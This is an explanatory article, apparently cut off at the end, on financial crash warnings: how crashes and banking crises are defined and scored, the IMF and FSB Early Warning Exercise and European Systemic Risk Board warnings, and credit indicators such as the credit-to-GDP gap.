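# Financial crash warnings, bubble predictions and markets that react to them

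## What counts as a warning of a financial crash, and how is it scored?

Financial crash warnings are statements that a market or banking system is heading for, or exposed to, a sudden and damaging fall. Central banks, international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and academic groups all issue them. Some are based on a single measure, such as how fast a country's lending has grown, others on the judgement of committees, and a few on formulas that give a date. The practice is older than the global financial crisis of 2007–09, which few forecasters saw coming, but it became a regular official activity because of that crisis. The word "crash" covers several different events, and a list of successful warnings is of little use without a count of the failures.

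### Bubbles, crashes and banking crises

A bubble is a rise in an asset's price well beyond what its expected earnings justify. Nobody can observe expected earnings, so economists dispute how to measure a bubble, and some doubt the idea is useful. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) responds to the best-known doubter, the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. By his definition, a boom is not a bubble if nobody could have foreseen its end.

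A stock market crash is easier to define, since the definition needs only prices and a cut-off. Greenwood and colleagues use a drawdown (the fall from a peak to the following low) of at least 40% within two years. The cut-off is a choice, and it leaves out some poor investments. Airline shares, for example, rose steeply before 1980 and then drifted slightly downwards for two years, which does not count as a crash.

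Defining a banking crisis takes more judgement. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, define one as significant distress in the banking system together with significant government intervention, but severe losses suffice on their own: bad loans above 20% of all loans, closures of banks that hold at least 20% of the system's assets, or rescue costs above 5% of GDP. Otherwise, the government must have used at least three of six measures, including deposit freezes, large nationalisations and emergency lending above 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities. They count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

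The bank failures of 2023 are not recorded as banking crises. Three American regional banks with 2.0% of US deposits collapsed that spring, as did Credit Suisse, which held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets. Swiss emergency lending reached 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the threshold. A warning in 2022 of a Swiss banking crisis would therefore be scored as a false alarm, although the country's second-largest bank failed within months.

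These events overlap only in part, so a method that works for one may not work for another. The Wall Street crash of 1987 did little damage outside finance, and banks can fail with no bubble beforehand. Most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in their latest update followed shocks from outside the financial sector, such as the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 and hit Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan. There is no particular reason to expect an indicator that tracks credit booms to catch those, and even less reason to expect it of a formula for share prices. Researchers sometimes narrow the target for this reason. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2018 study by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, left out crises that countries had imported from abroad. That is sensible for a test of whether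 domestic booms end badly, but it means the study's scores don't measure how often a country will get a warning before its banks fail, whatever the cause.

### Vulnerability, probability and date

Warnings also differ in how much they commit the forecaster to. The most cautious kind identifies a vulnerability. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) treats shocks as inherently hard to predict, but says officials can monitor four weaknesses that would make a shock worse: high asset prices, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, heavy borrowing within the financial sector, and funding that investors can withdraw at short notice. In May 2026, hedge fund borrowing was near its all-time high, but business and household debt had fallen relative to GDP to levels last seen in the early 2000s.

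Such an assessment gives no probability or date. Neither does the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which warned in November that share valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms. The warning would not be wrong even if those shares doubled, and it's hard to see what would show that it was. Vulnerability warnings instead help supervisors decide where to build up protection. The Federal Reserve, for example, uses its assessment to help decide how much extra capital large banks must hold against above-normal losses.

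A forecaster who warns that a crash has become more likely runs a greater risk of being proved wrong. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart gave an early example of this kind of warning in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998). They monitored several economic indicators and treated a reading beyond a set threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Greenwood and colleagues did something similar for shares. They identified every case since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had returned 100% or more over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. Of these 40 run-ups, 21 (53%) ended in a crash within the next two years, compared with 14% for any industry in any two-year period. Crashes were more common after steeper rises, occurring in 12 of the 15 run-ups that reached 150%.

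Fama still has a point, since average returns after a 100% run-up roughly matched the market's. The industries that did not crash gained another 46% over two years, which raised the average. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years. A warning can therefore be right about the odds of a crash even if investors would not, on average, profit from selling.

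The boldest warnings name a date, and the best-known source of them is the log-periodic model, a formula that fits a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth with oscillations that speed up. The same industry data show how hard crashes are to date. When a crash did come, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first qualified, and they rose another 30% in the meantime. Computer hardware shares qualified in March 1999 and peaked 17 months later, after more than doubling again, so a correct crash warning issued that March would have looked wrong for nearly a year and a half.

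### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score warnings, researchers first define the event, the threshold and the period within which the event must follow. A hit is an event that follows a warning within that period, a miss is an event that comes without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning that no event follows within the period. The lead time is the time between the warning and the event.

Whether a warning counts as correct depends heavily on how long it is given to come true. Aldasoro and colleagues allow three years, but note that the final year before a crisis could be excluded because by then it is too late for major preventive steps. Their main credit measure, the credit-to-GDP gap (the distance between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's slow-moving trend), often crosses its threshold five to seven years before a crisis. The scoring rule counts those early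 crossings as false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues think they still identify a real build-up of risk, which is a fair defence for a supervisor who can wait. But the period needs a limit, because almost every warning comes true if given long enough. Greenwood and colleagues chose two years partly so that someone who called a bubble in 1996 could not claim to have been proved right in 2000.

The hit rate is the share of crises that a warning preceded, and the false alarm rate is the share of calm periods in which the warning was on. The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, so lower is better. A ratio of one means that the indicator does no better than chance.

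Both rates depend on the threshold. Britain had banking crises in 1991 and 2007. A threshold of 9 percentage points for the credit-to-GDP gap gives warnings before both, along with some false alarms. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but above 11.5 points it also removes the warning for 2007, and the hit rate drops to 50%. Lowering it below 9 only adds false alarms, because both crises are already caught.

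The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. A useless indicator follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, while a perfect one reaches a 100% hit rate with no false alarms. The area under the curve is the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis period than in a randomly chosen calm one, so it is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. For the credit-to-GDP gap, Aldasoro and colleagues report areas between 0.75 and 0.81, depending on the forecast horizon.

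The area under the curve does not determine which threshold to use. That depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm, and Drehmann and Juselius stress in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) that the costs and benefits of acting are difficult to assess. The BIS study avoids this assessment by following a convention, which is to use the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that catch at least two thirds of past crises.

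### From a score to a probability

A high hit rate does not mean that a warning is probably right. For that one also needs the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the periods studied, before anyone consults an indicator. With base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false alarm rate *f*, the chance of a crisis after a warning is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Aldasoro and colleagues report that the credit-to-GDP gap, at its threshold of 9, predicted 80% of crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 25.7%. Multiplying the two gives a false alarm rate of about 21%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 quarters under two assumed base rates.

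| | 20% of quarters precede a crisis | 5% of quarters precede a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis quarters | 200 | 50 |
| Pre-crisis quarters with a warning | 160 | 40 |
| Calm quarters | 800 | 950 |
| Calm quarters with a warning | 164 | 195 |
| Chance of crisis, given a warning | 49% | 17% |

The indicator is equally good in both columns. A warning multiplies the odds of a crisis by about 3.9, the inverse of the indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, whatever the odds were before. It raises odds of one to four to roughly even, but odds of one to nineteen only to about one to five.

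The BIS study mistakenly describes a noise-to-signal ratio of about 20% as one false call for every five correct ones. That would be true only if pre-crisis and calm periods were equally common, but calm periods are far more common. Elsewhere, the study gives a rule of thumb of around 50% for the chance of a crisis after a breach, with the caution that this figure depends heavily on the sample.

The table is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the BIS result, because Aldasoro and colleagues count a crisis as a hit if the gap exceeds the threshold in any of the twelve quarters before it, but count every calm quarter above the threshold as a false alarm. If the gap was above the threshold in only 40% of pre-crisis quarters, the 49% would fall to 33%. The 20% base rate may also be too high. Thirty crises with twelve quarters before each make at most 360 pre-crisis quarters, out of several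 thousand for 42 economies with data that often start in 1980, so the true share is probably closer to 5%. The 50% rule of thumb is presumably based on a different way of counting.

### Too few crises

All these numbers come from small samples. There have been 164 crises since 1970, but the BIS study could test the credit-to-GDP gap on only 30 because long credit statistics exist mainly for richer countries. Comparing several indicators on equal terms reduced the sample to 19 crises, 12 of which were part of the global crisis of 2008.

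In that common sample, the gap gave warning of 15 of the 19 crises. One crisis more or less would change the hit rate by five percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 92%. That interval is too narrow because it treats the 19 crises as independent. If the 12 crises of 2008 were a single event that hit many countries, the sample contains only eight events. The noise-to-signal ratio also depends on the sample. It is 25.7% on all available data and 32.6% on the common set, and the higher ratio would lower the 49% in the table to about 43%.

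The scores probably also overstate how well the indicators predict crises, because Aldasoro and colleagues picked each threshold using the same crises on which they then scored it. With so few cases, a threshold can fit accidents of the past. In the indicators' favour, both samples produced the same threshold of 9 for the gap, and other researchers have found similar credit measures informative as far back as the 1870s.

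Share prices offer more data, but not as much more as the number of crashes suggests. Eight of the 21 US industry crashes that Greenwood and colleagues found belong to just two booms, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s. As a check, they looked at other countries and found 107 run-ups, half of which crashed. The base rate of crashes there was 24%, so a run-up roughly doubled the risk, whereas in the United States it nearly quadrupled it. The finding that run-ups raise the risk of a crash looks solid, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

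All of this scoring assumes that a warning does not affect whether a crisis happens. If banks, investors or governments act on a warning, they may prevent the crisis, so that a good warning is scored as a false alarm, or bring it on, so that a poor warning is scored as a hit.

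## What did the official early-warning exercises set up after 2008 catch and miss?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member countries, did not foresee the crisis of 2007–09. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), which reviews the IMF's work independently of its management, found few clear warnings in what staff had told members from 2004 until the crisis broke out. In April 2006, shortly before US house prices peaked, IMF staff wrote that the effect of a slowing housing market on the financial sector was "likely to be limited". A year later they still expected strong growth and thought the risks had declined.

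IMF staff had noticed many of the dangers. The *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly public review of financial risks, had covered complacent investors and the spread of complex debt instruments, but its headlines were reassuring and it gave no estimate of how bad things could get. Some governments complained to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office about a "laundry list" of warnings. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, said in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks, which is roughly what happened two years later. The office found that nobody at the IMF followed this up. The IMF warned most prominently about a disorderly fall in the dollar, but investors bought dollars for safety when the crisis came.

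The evaluators blamed groupthink, deference to the authorities in large countries and a general belief that rich economies did not have major financial crises. That belief had shaped the IMF's tools. The Vulnerability Exercise, which the IMF set up after the Asian crisis of the late 1990s to rate countries' exposure to crises, left out the advanced economies. Staff were no franker in private, telling the IMF's Executive Board in a restricted session as late as July 2007 that the global expansion would remain strong.

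### How the Early Warning Exercise works

In 2008 the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF to run a regular Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks and financial regulators. A trial run took place in spring 2009. The exercise covers tail risks, meaning events judged unlikely but very damaging, and how trouble could spread between markets and countries.

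Like the Federal Reserve's report, the exercise is meant to find weaknesses early enough for governments to correct them. The IMF (2010) described its purpose as preventing crises and limiting their damage, and in a later factsheet, *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), said the exercise does not try to predict crises.

*The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson 2014), a background study for the IMF's evaluation office, describes how the exercise is prepared. A senior IMF official assembles a team from several departments. The team collects possible topics from investors, visits to financial centres and a conference call with academics. It then agrees the choice with the First Deputy Managing Director, the IMF's second-in-command, who gives the presentation. Other departments do not review the draft as they usually would, and the team often decides on content late to keep it current.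 FSB staff prepare their own presentation in parallel, starting from their members' financial stability reports. They tend to focus more than the IMF team on unfinished regulation and on risks that are already fairly likely.

The IMF team also draws on ratings of individual countries. After the crisis the IMF extended its Vulnerability Exercise to advanced and low-income economies, and by 2014 three versions covered about 150 countries. The version for 49 emerging markets resembles the signalling method of Kaminsky and colleagues. It uses 28 variables, such as public debt and banks' capital, and gives each a threshold that minimises the percentage of crises missed plus the percentage of false alarms. A current account deficit above 2.5% of GDP, for example, counts as a warning sign. Variables with better records get more weight. One that missed 30% of crises and gave false alarms 40% of the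 time would score 30 (100 minus 70). Staff then rescale the weights to add up to one.

For the 33 advanced economies, staff combined red, orange and green flags from models covering house prices, banks, public finances and other areas, using judgement to set the weights. They rated a country highly vulnerable if its number of flags was at least one standard deviation above the average. Because the rating is relative, no country would move into a worse category if every advanced economy became more fragile by the same amount. This is a drawback in a tool meant to catch another crisis like that of 2008. The low-income version estimates how exposed a country is to a sharp fall in growth caused by events abroad.

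In all three versions, the IMF's country specialists have the final say. In mid-2013 they agreed with the models on two thirds of countries and otherwise raised the rating about as often as they lowered it, which suggests they were not going easy on the governments they deal with. The country ratings go to IMF management, and staff can share them with the country concerned, but the IMF does not publish them.

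Ministers and central bank governors hear the two presentations behind closed doors at the IMF's spring and annual meetings. Each of the 24 constituencies, the groups of countries that share a seat on the Executive Board, may send two people. When Robinson wrote, about 80 people attended, including officials and guests. Only the designated lead speakers receive papers in advance. Nobody takes formal minutes or sums up the discussion. Afterwards the FSB sends its presentation to its members, while the IMF keeps its own confidential.

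For the first few years, the two institutions also agreed on an Early Warning List of key risks, which the Executive Board received before the presentation. They dropped it in 2012, partly because it took a lot of work and partly because the final presentations did not always follow it closely. The list was also confidential, but it was the closest the exercise came to a record that someone could later score.

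### The warning of April 2013

The exercise's best-known success was a warning about the end of unconventional monetary policy. After 2008 the US Federal Reserve and other central banks had bought huge quantities of bonds to hold down long-term interest rates, and some of the cheap money had flowed into emerging markets. In April 2013 the IMF team told ministers to prepare for volatility when the United States withdrew this support. It analysed how emerging markets would fare if long-term US rates rose faster than expected, and recommended ways to reduce the danger. On 22 May the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, testified to Congress, and the prospect of slower bond purchases alarmed investors. In the "taper tantrum" that followed, emerging-market bond yields rose much further than standard models had predicted.

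Public messages from the same meetings were weaker. In its main economic forecast, the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF judged that any rise in emerging markets' borrowing costs relative to US rates would probably be limited and temporary. The *Global Financial Stability Report* remarked that these countries could prove vulnerable to higher global rates, and discussed the subject in a box in a later chapter. Robinson traces the difference to an argument inside the IMF. Most of its economic models implied that a US recovery strong enough to justify higher rates would be good for everyone, but some staff feared a disorderly reaction in financial markets.

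The confidential warning was right about the mechanism and clearly better than the public ones. It was less accurate about timing, because the team saw the danger as medium-term and market pressure left ministers only a month to act. There is no sign that any minister used the warning. An internal IMF group on tail risks had listed the same danger in February, but as one of 19 risks.

Zettelmeyer (2018) studied the exercise for the evaluation office in *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance*, reading the outlines of every presentation from 2013 to 2017 and interviewing team leaders and policymakers. He found other early warnings. The IMF team raised long-term stagnation in rich countries in 2012, before the phrase "secular stagnation" became common, and a Chinese slowdown in October 2013, six months before the IMF did so publicly. In April 2015 it pointed to the danger of growing US protectionism.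 Zettelmeyer gives these as examples, not a full list, so an outsider cannot work out a hit rate without knowing how many other topics the team raised and which shocks it overlooked.

From October 2016 to April 2018, the presentations dealt mainly with politics, technology and declining trust. Attendees found the topics interesting, and some of those topics look prescient. Zettelmeyer worried that ministers no longer had a confidential forum where the IMF talked to them about financial risks.

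### What the IMF's public warnings missed

The public report is easier to assess. Zettelmeyer thought the IMF could reasonably be expected to raise the possibility of an event in the two or three years before it, but not to get the date right. No global or major regional financial crisis occurred between 2013 and 2017, so he listed six events that rattled markets and could have become one.

| Event | Coverage in earlier issues of the *Global Financial Stability Report* |
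|---|---|
| Taper tantrum, May 2013 | Remarks on emerging markets' sensitivity to US rates, but not as a main risk |
| Commodity price fall, 2014–15 | No analysis of the danger to financial stability |
| Greece's near-exit from the euro, July 2015 | None, though one issue in 2013 raised a possible return of the euro debt crisis |
| Turbulence in Chinese shares and currency, 2015 | None, though three issues warned about Chinese corporate debt |
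| Falls in advanced economies' share prices, early 2016 | Repeated warnings that prices were stretched |
| British vote to leave the EU, June 2016 | One mention two months before, without analysis of the financial effects |

Zettelmeyer counts one hit, the share price falls of early 2016. The count depends on how closely a warning has to match the event. The IMF could also get credit for Greece and perhaps for China under a looser standard. Even the 2016 hit is open to objection, because almost any fall in share prices would have borne out a warning about stretched valuations. The sample is also very small, with only six events, all picked with hindsight. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2019 evaluation, which drew on Zettelmeyer's work, likewise concluded that IMF staff covered the tantrum, the commodity slump and the Chinese turbulence at length, but only after each had begun. Five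 years earlier, the office had found that the IMF still could not give timely warning of important systemic risks.

The commodity slump is the hardest miss to excuse. It contributed to recessions and company failures in countries including Brazil, Russia and Nigeria. Zettelmeyer points out that tighter global credit and lower commodity prices have typically set off emerging-market crises since the 1820s. The IMF gave credit a great deal of attention and ignored commodity prices, although its specialists knew about the danger. They had discussed it in special sections of the *World Economic Outlook* in 2013, and that September an internal list of global risks included a sustained fall in commodity prices, which staff rated as a low risk. As in 2006, a problem that people inside the institution had seen did not reach its main message.

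A warning issued after a bad event can still be justified. In an example from Zettelmeyer, staff issue a warning whenever they think a bad event has at least a 2% chance of happening. They mistakenly put the chance of one event at 1%, when it is really 20%, so they don't warn. The event happens, and the chance of a repeat drops to 5%. Staff are right to issue a warning now, because 5% is still above their threshold.

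### False alarms, or crises averted?

IMF staff also warned about many things that did not happen. Eight of the ten issues of the *Global Financial Stability Report* from 2013 to 2017 treated a corporate debt crisis in China as a top concern, but none occurred. One European official complained to the evaluators that the IMF "cries wolf when there are no wolves and misses the bear". Zettelmeyer considers this unfair because the staff's job is to describe what might go wrong, though he concedes that they deserve some blame if they name the same risk for years and a different one materializes.

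Neither he nor the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office counts such warnings as failures. Most unlikely events do not happen, however well founded the warning. In a footnote to its 2019 evaluation, the office added that it could not be ruled out that warnings led governments to act early, and so averted the danger or softened its effects. That is possible, but the same could be said of any false alarm, and the evaluators did not name a crisis that governments had avoided in this way.

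IMF warnings usually combine a shock, which nobody can time, with a claim about how much damage it would do. Zettelmeyer therefore proposes a better test, which is to wait for the shock and see whether the damage follows. Emerging markets suffered such a shock in 2015 and 2016, when commodity prices collapsed and capital inflows dried up about as abruptly as in 2008–09. The IMF's earlier analysis implied that countries whose companies had borrowed heavily in foreign currency would be in serious trouble. Several had recessions, but with a few exceptions, such as Venezuela, they avoided debt crises.

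This could mean that the IMF had exaggerated the danger. Or governments may have protected themselves by building up reserves and requiring banks to hold more capital, possibly on the IMF's own advice. In the second case, the warning would have been self-defeating, because acting on it made the predicted event less likely. Zettelmeyer left the question to future research, which would need to establish which countries changed policy before the shock, and why.

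### The argument over secrecy

It is also hard to show that the confidential exercise's warnings averted crises. Robinson interviewed national officials, Executive Board members and IMF staff, and very few of the officials could name a policy that the exercise had influenced. The two small exceptions he reports were a central bank governor who asked his staff to look into a risk raised at a meeting, and a finance minister whose speech used an idea from one of the meetings. IMF staff thought that some participants' views had shifted, which is plausible but hard to verify. Robinson cautioned that the exercise was at most five years old and that his conclusions were tentative.

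In a survey for the 2019 evaluation, more than 90% of the Executive Board offices that expressed a view thought their authorities found the presentation useful. Robinson had heard that participants valued talking to their counterparts more than the warnings.

The argument for secrecy is that ministers speak more freely in private and IMF staff can describe an alarming possibility without helping to cause it. A public statement that a country might suffer a run on its currency could start one. Staff choose their words with this risk in mind even in the *Global Financial Stability Report*.

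The most obvious drawback is that the warnings reach few people. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, fewer than a third of member countries have direct access to the presentations, and even in those that do, most senior officials never learn what was discussed. Ministers rarely brief their staff. In one major country, senior officials did not know that the Executive Board receives a briefing beforehand. The people who would have to tighten bank rules or build up reserves may therefore never hear the warning. The IMF says in its factsheet that it follows up the findings through its regular monitoring of countries, but Robinson found little attempt at this in 2014, and no later evaluation seems to have checked.

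The benefits of privacy are also smaller than they appear. Robinson found that ministers were sometimes defensive even in the closed room, and that much of the material was not especially confidential because people outside the IMF were already discussing it. The restricted briefings before 2008 were as optimistic as the public reports, which suggests that privacy alone does not make an institution candid.

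The April 2013 warning is the best evidence on the other side, because the private message was sharper than the public ones. But the exercise also differs from the IMF's public reports in that its team works outside the normal chain of review. That independence may have made the warning franker, and the IMF could in principle keep the team independent while publishing more. Robinson recommended releasing the main conclusions, perhaps in a speech. Zettelmeyer preferred to repeat the presentation for less senior officials, and warned against reforms that would take away the team's freedom.

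No full evaluation of the exercise appears to have followed in 2025 or 2026. An April 2026 IMF progress report on the evaluation office's work deals with fiscal advice and climate. The IMF also planned to complete a wider review of its surveillance in 2026. Prompted by that review, Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, argued in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that internal clearance still weakens what staff say about large countries. He noted that staff had called the US fiscal path "a growing global stability risk" in their annual report on the country, but that neither the managing director's main speech that spring nor the *World Economic Outlook* repeated the warning. His complaint is about economic surveillance in general, but it closely resembles the 2011 diagnosis and suggests that publishing a warning is of limited use if reviewers soften it first or the institution's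 leaders do not repeat it.

### Public warnings in Europe

The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created in 2010 to monitor its financial system as a whole, can issue public warnings to individual countries. In November 2016 it published warnings to eight countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, about house prices and household debt. In 2019 it judged that six of the eight had not done enough and published formal recommendations to them, which governments must either follow or explain why they have not. Robinson found this kind of follow-up missing from the IMF and FSB exercise.

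Some governments did act, although it is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced them. The board sent Germany a warning in 2019 and a recommendation dated December 2021. In January 2022, German regulators announced that banks would need more capital, including an extra amount against home loans. The board published its recommendation the following month. The regulators may have been responding to the recommendation, to the prospect of its publication or to their own analysis of rising home prices.

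House prices fell in Germany, Sweden and several other countries the board had warned after interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but no banking crisis followed. The board's statements look fairly good as warnings about housing, but as warnings of a banking crisis they were false alarms, unless the extra capital helped to prevent one. In September 2022 the board issued its first general warning about the whole EU financial system. The large bank failures of the following spring were in Switzerland and the United States, which the board does not cover. Because the board publishes its warnings, outsiders can debate how to score them.

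## How well do credit indicators predict banking crises?

Credit indicators are easier to check for accuracy than committees' warnings because each has a number and a threshold. Nearly all are based on the idea that banking crises tend to follow periods when lending grows much faster than the economy.

### Why credit booms should end badly

The economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger gave the classic account of how lending booms lead to banking crises in the 1970s. In good times lenders relax their terms, and borrowers use the money to buy property and shares. Prices rise, which makes existing loans look safer because the collateral is worth more, so lenders lend even more. When prices stop rising or interest rates go up, some borrowers cannot repay. They sell, prices fall, and banks lose money on loans that had seemed well secured.

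Many officials doubt that anyone can use credit indicators to predict crises. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, point out that the three main US policymakers of 2008, Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, all considered crises unpredictable. Some economic models support this view. In these models, depositors run because they expect other depositors to run, so a run can start without any measurable change beforehand. Crises could still be partly predictable if heavy debt makes a banking system fragile for years before an unexpected event breaks it. A credit indicator might then identify the dangerous years but not the date.

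### How the indicators work

The best-known indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, starts from the total debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP. It counts credit from all lenders because banks may supply only part of it. Mathias Drehmann, one of the BIS economists behind the gap, calculated that domestic banks provided 30% of credit in the United States, according to American Banker's *Regulators Snub Sign That May Predict Next Crisis, BIS Says*. In Britain, a gap based on all lending looked unusual before the crisis of 2007, but a gap based on bank lending alone did not, because banks had been turning their loans into securities and selling them.

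The next step is to estimate the ratio's trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through economic data. If *y* is the credit ratio in each quarter and *τ* is the trend, the filter picks the trend that minimises

Σ(*y*ₜ − *τ*ₜ)² + *λ* Σ[(*τ*ₜ₊₁ − *τ*ₜ) − (*τ*ₜ − *τ*ₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. The smoothing parameter *λ* sets the weight on the second sum. Economists who study ordinary business cycles in quarterly data set it to 1,600. BIS economists use 400,000, because credit cycles last about four times as long and the usual rule multiplies *λ* by the fourth power of that ratio (1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600). This larger value makes the trend move very slowly.

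The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. BIS staff rerun the calculation when new data arrive and keep only the last point of the new trend. If credit is 160% of GDP and the trend is 148%, the gap is 12 percentage points.

The debt service ratio measures the burden of debt by dividing interest and principal repayments by income. The BIS compares the ratio with the country's own average over the previous 20 years. Few countries collect data on repayments, so BIS staff estimate them from interest rates, maturities and the stock of debt. The ratio rises when interest rates do, even if nobody borrows more. It may also catch debt that builds up slowly, which the credit-to-GDP gap can miss because the trend used to calculate the gap rises too.

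The two indicators are useful at different times. A 2018 study by Aldasoro and colleagues found that one quarter before a crisis, the area under the curve was 0.84 for the debt service ratio and 0.80 for the credit-to-GDP gap. Three years before, the figures were 0.69 and 0.77. The differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but the pattern makes sense because borrowing rises early in a boom and debt payments rise later.

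### What the BIS found in 2018

The BIS study chose each indicator's threshold the same way it chose the gap's. It then repeated the search, also requiring that inflation-adjusted house prices had been more than 11% above their trend at some point in the three years before the debt indicator crossed its threshold.

| | Threshold, alone | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio | Threshold, with house prices | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio |
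|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 9.0 | 80% | 25.7% | 4.0 | 68% | 20.9% |
| Debt service ratio, all private borrowers | 1.8 | 68% | 22.4% | 0.4 | 67% | 11.8% |
| Debt service ratio, households | 1.4 | 68% | 18.7% | 0.5 | 69% | 12.1% |
| Growth of cross-border lending relative to GDP | 34 | 72% | 27.3% | 19 | 70% | 19.0% |

The debt service thresholds are percentage points above the 20-year average. The cross-border figure is growth over three years.

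Adding house prices helped the debt service ratio most, almost halving its noise-to-signal ratio with hardly any loss of hits. If 5% of quarters precede a crisis, that would raise the chance of a crisis after a warning from about 19% to 31%. These figures are somewhat generous, because a single reading above the threshold counts as a hit. The gap improved less, and the share of crises it caught fell from 80% to 68%.

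The house price condition uses past prices because property prices tend to slow or fall in the last year before a crisis. A rule that required high prices and high debt at the same time would stop giving a warning just when the risk was highest. House prices alone were uninformative in that final year.

Estimates of how often a crisis follows a warning vary considerably, even within the BIS. In 2016, the BIS's *Early warning indicators* estimated that a crisis followed two thirds of gap readings above 10. In 2018, the BIS's rule of thumb was about 50% for any of the indicators. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the gap's false alarm rate, which implies many hundreds of readings above 9 that were not followed by a crisis within three years.

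### A simpler test with more crises

Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and two other economists estimated the probability of a banking crisis directly, using annual data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They used a list of 50 crises that draws on bank share prices as well as historical accounts. To be on the list, a crisis had to involve either a panic or both widespread bank failures and a fall of more than 30% in bank shares. A crisis began in 4% of country-years.

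A country counted as being in the "red zone" when its three-year credit growth was in the top fifth of the whole sample and its asset price growth over the same period was in the top third. Businesses and households had separate red zones. Business debt had to rise by more than about 9% of GDP during a boom in share prices, and household debt by more than 7.6% of GDP during a boom in house prices.

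| | Crisis within one year | Crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | about 4% | about 7% |
| Business red zone | 13% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 37% |

Credit growth alone was a much weaker guide. An increase in debt one standard deviation above the norm raised the probability of a crisis within three years by only about five percentage points. Crises were common when lending and prices had both risen quickly, as Minsky and Kindleberger would have expected. *When to Lean Against the Wind?* (Richter, Schularick and Wachtel, 2018), a study of 17 countries over nearly 150 years, also found that credit booms were much more likely to end in a crisis if house prices were booming too and banks were lending more relative to their deposits.

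When both sectors were in the red zone together, a crisis followed within three years in 79% of cases. That figure is based on only 19 country-years, and eight of them come from just three episodes, in Japan (1988–89), Spain (2005–07) and Iceland (2005–07).

The cut-offs come from the full sample, including years after each warning, so the results may benefit from hindsight. Recalculating the cut-offs each year from past data only lowered the estimated extra risk from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone. Leaving out everything after 2000 made little difference to the business result and strengthened the household one, so an economist could have found this pattern before 2008. The household measure did not predict crises in developing countries, although the sample there was small.

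The red zone missed 18 of the 50 crises. A looser "yellow zone" missed only nine, seven of which came soon after an earlier crisis, before credit had time to recover. The yellow zone also raised more false alarms, although about 64% of country-years in either red zone had no crisis in the next three years.

Greenwood and colleagues argue that governments should act on such odds unless they think false alarms are extremely costly. They note that economic growth was roughly normal after false alarms, which hints that the costs are small. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the cost of a false alarm is what a government gives up by restraining a harmless boom. The countries in question mostly let the boom run, so their growth doesn't measure that cost.

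*Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) gives credit less prominence. It applies a new statistical method to 69 crisis episodes in 990 observations and reports significant effects for economic growth and for the ratio of broad money to foreign exchange reserves. The model also included growth in domestic credit, but its macroeconomic variables did not include asset prices or a multi-year measure of credit, so the result provides little evidence about the combination that did best in the other studies.

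### The dispute over the filter

Critics of the credit-to-GDP gap have mostly objected to how its trend is estimated. The trend is calculated with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, and new data can change the estimates for past quarters, especially the most recent ones. In 2011 the economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found large differences between the gaps that officials would have calculated at the time and those calculated later with the full data. A regulator could therefore raise banks' capital requirements in response to a gap that is later revised down.

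James Hamilton, an econometrician, went further in 2018 and advised economists never to use the filter. He argued that it creates patterns that are not in the underlying data, treats the ends of a series differently from the middle, and is normally applied in a way that contradicts its own statistical basis. He proposed a regression instead. To find out whether credit is high today, one predicts it from its level about five years ago:

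*y*ₜ₊₂₀ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*y*ₜ + *β*₂*y*ₜ₋₁ + *β*₃*y*ₜ₋₂ + *β*₄*y*ₜ₋₃ + *ν*ₜ₊₂₀.

The gap is the error term *ν*, the part of today's credit ratio that its past does not explain.

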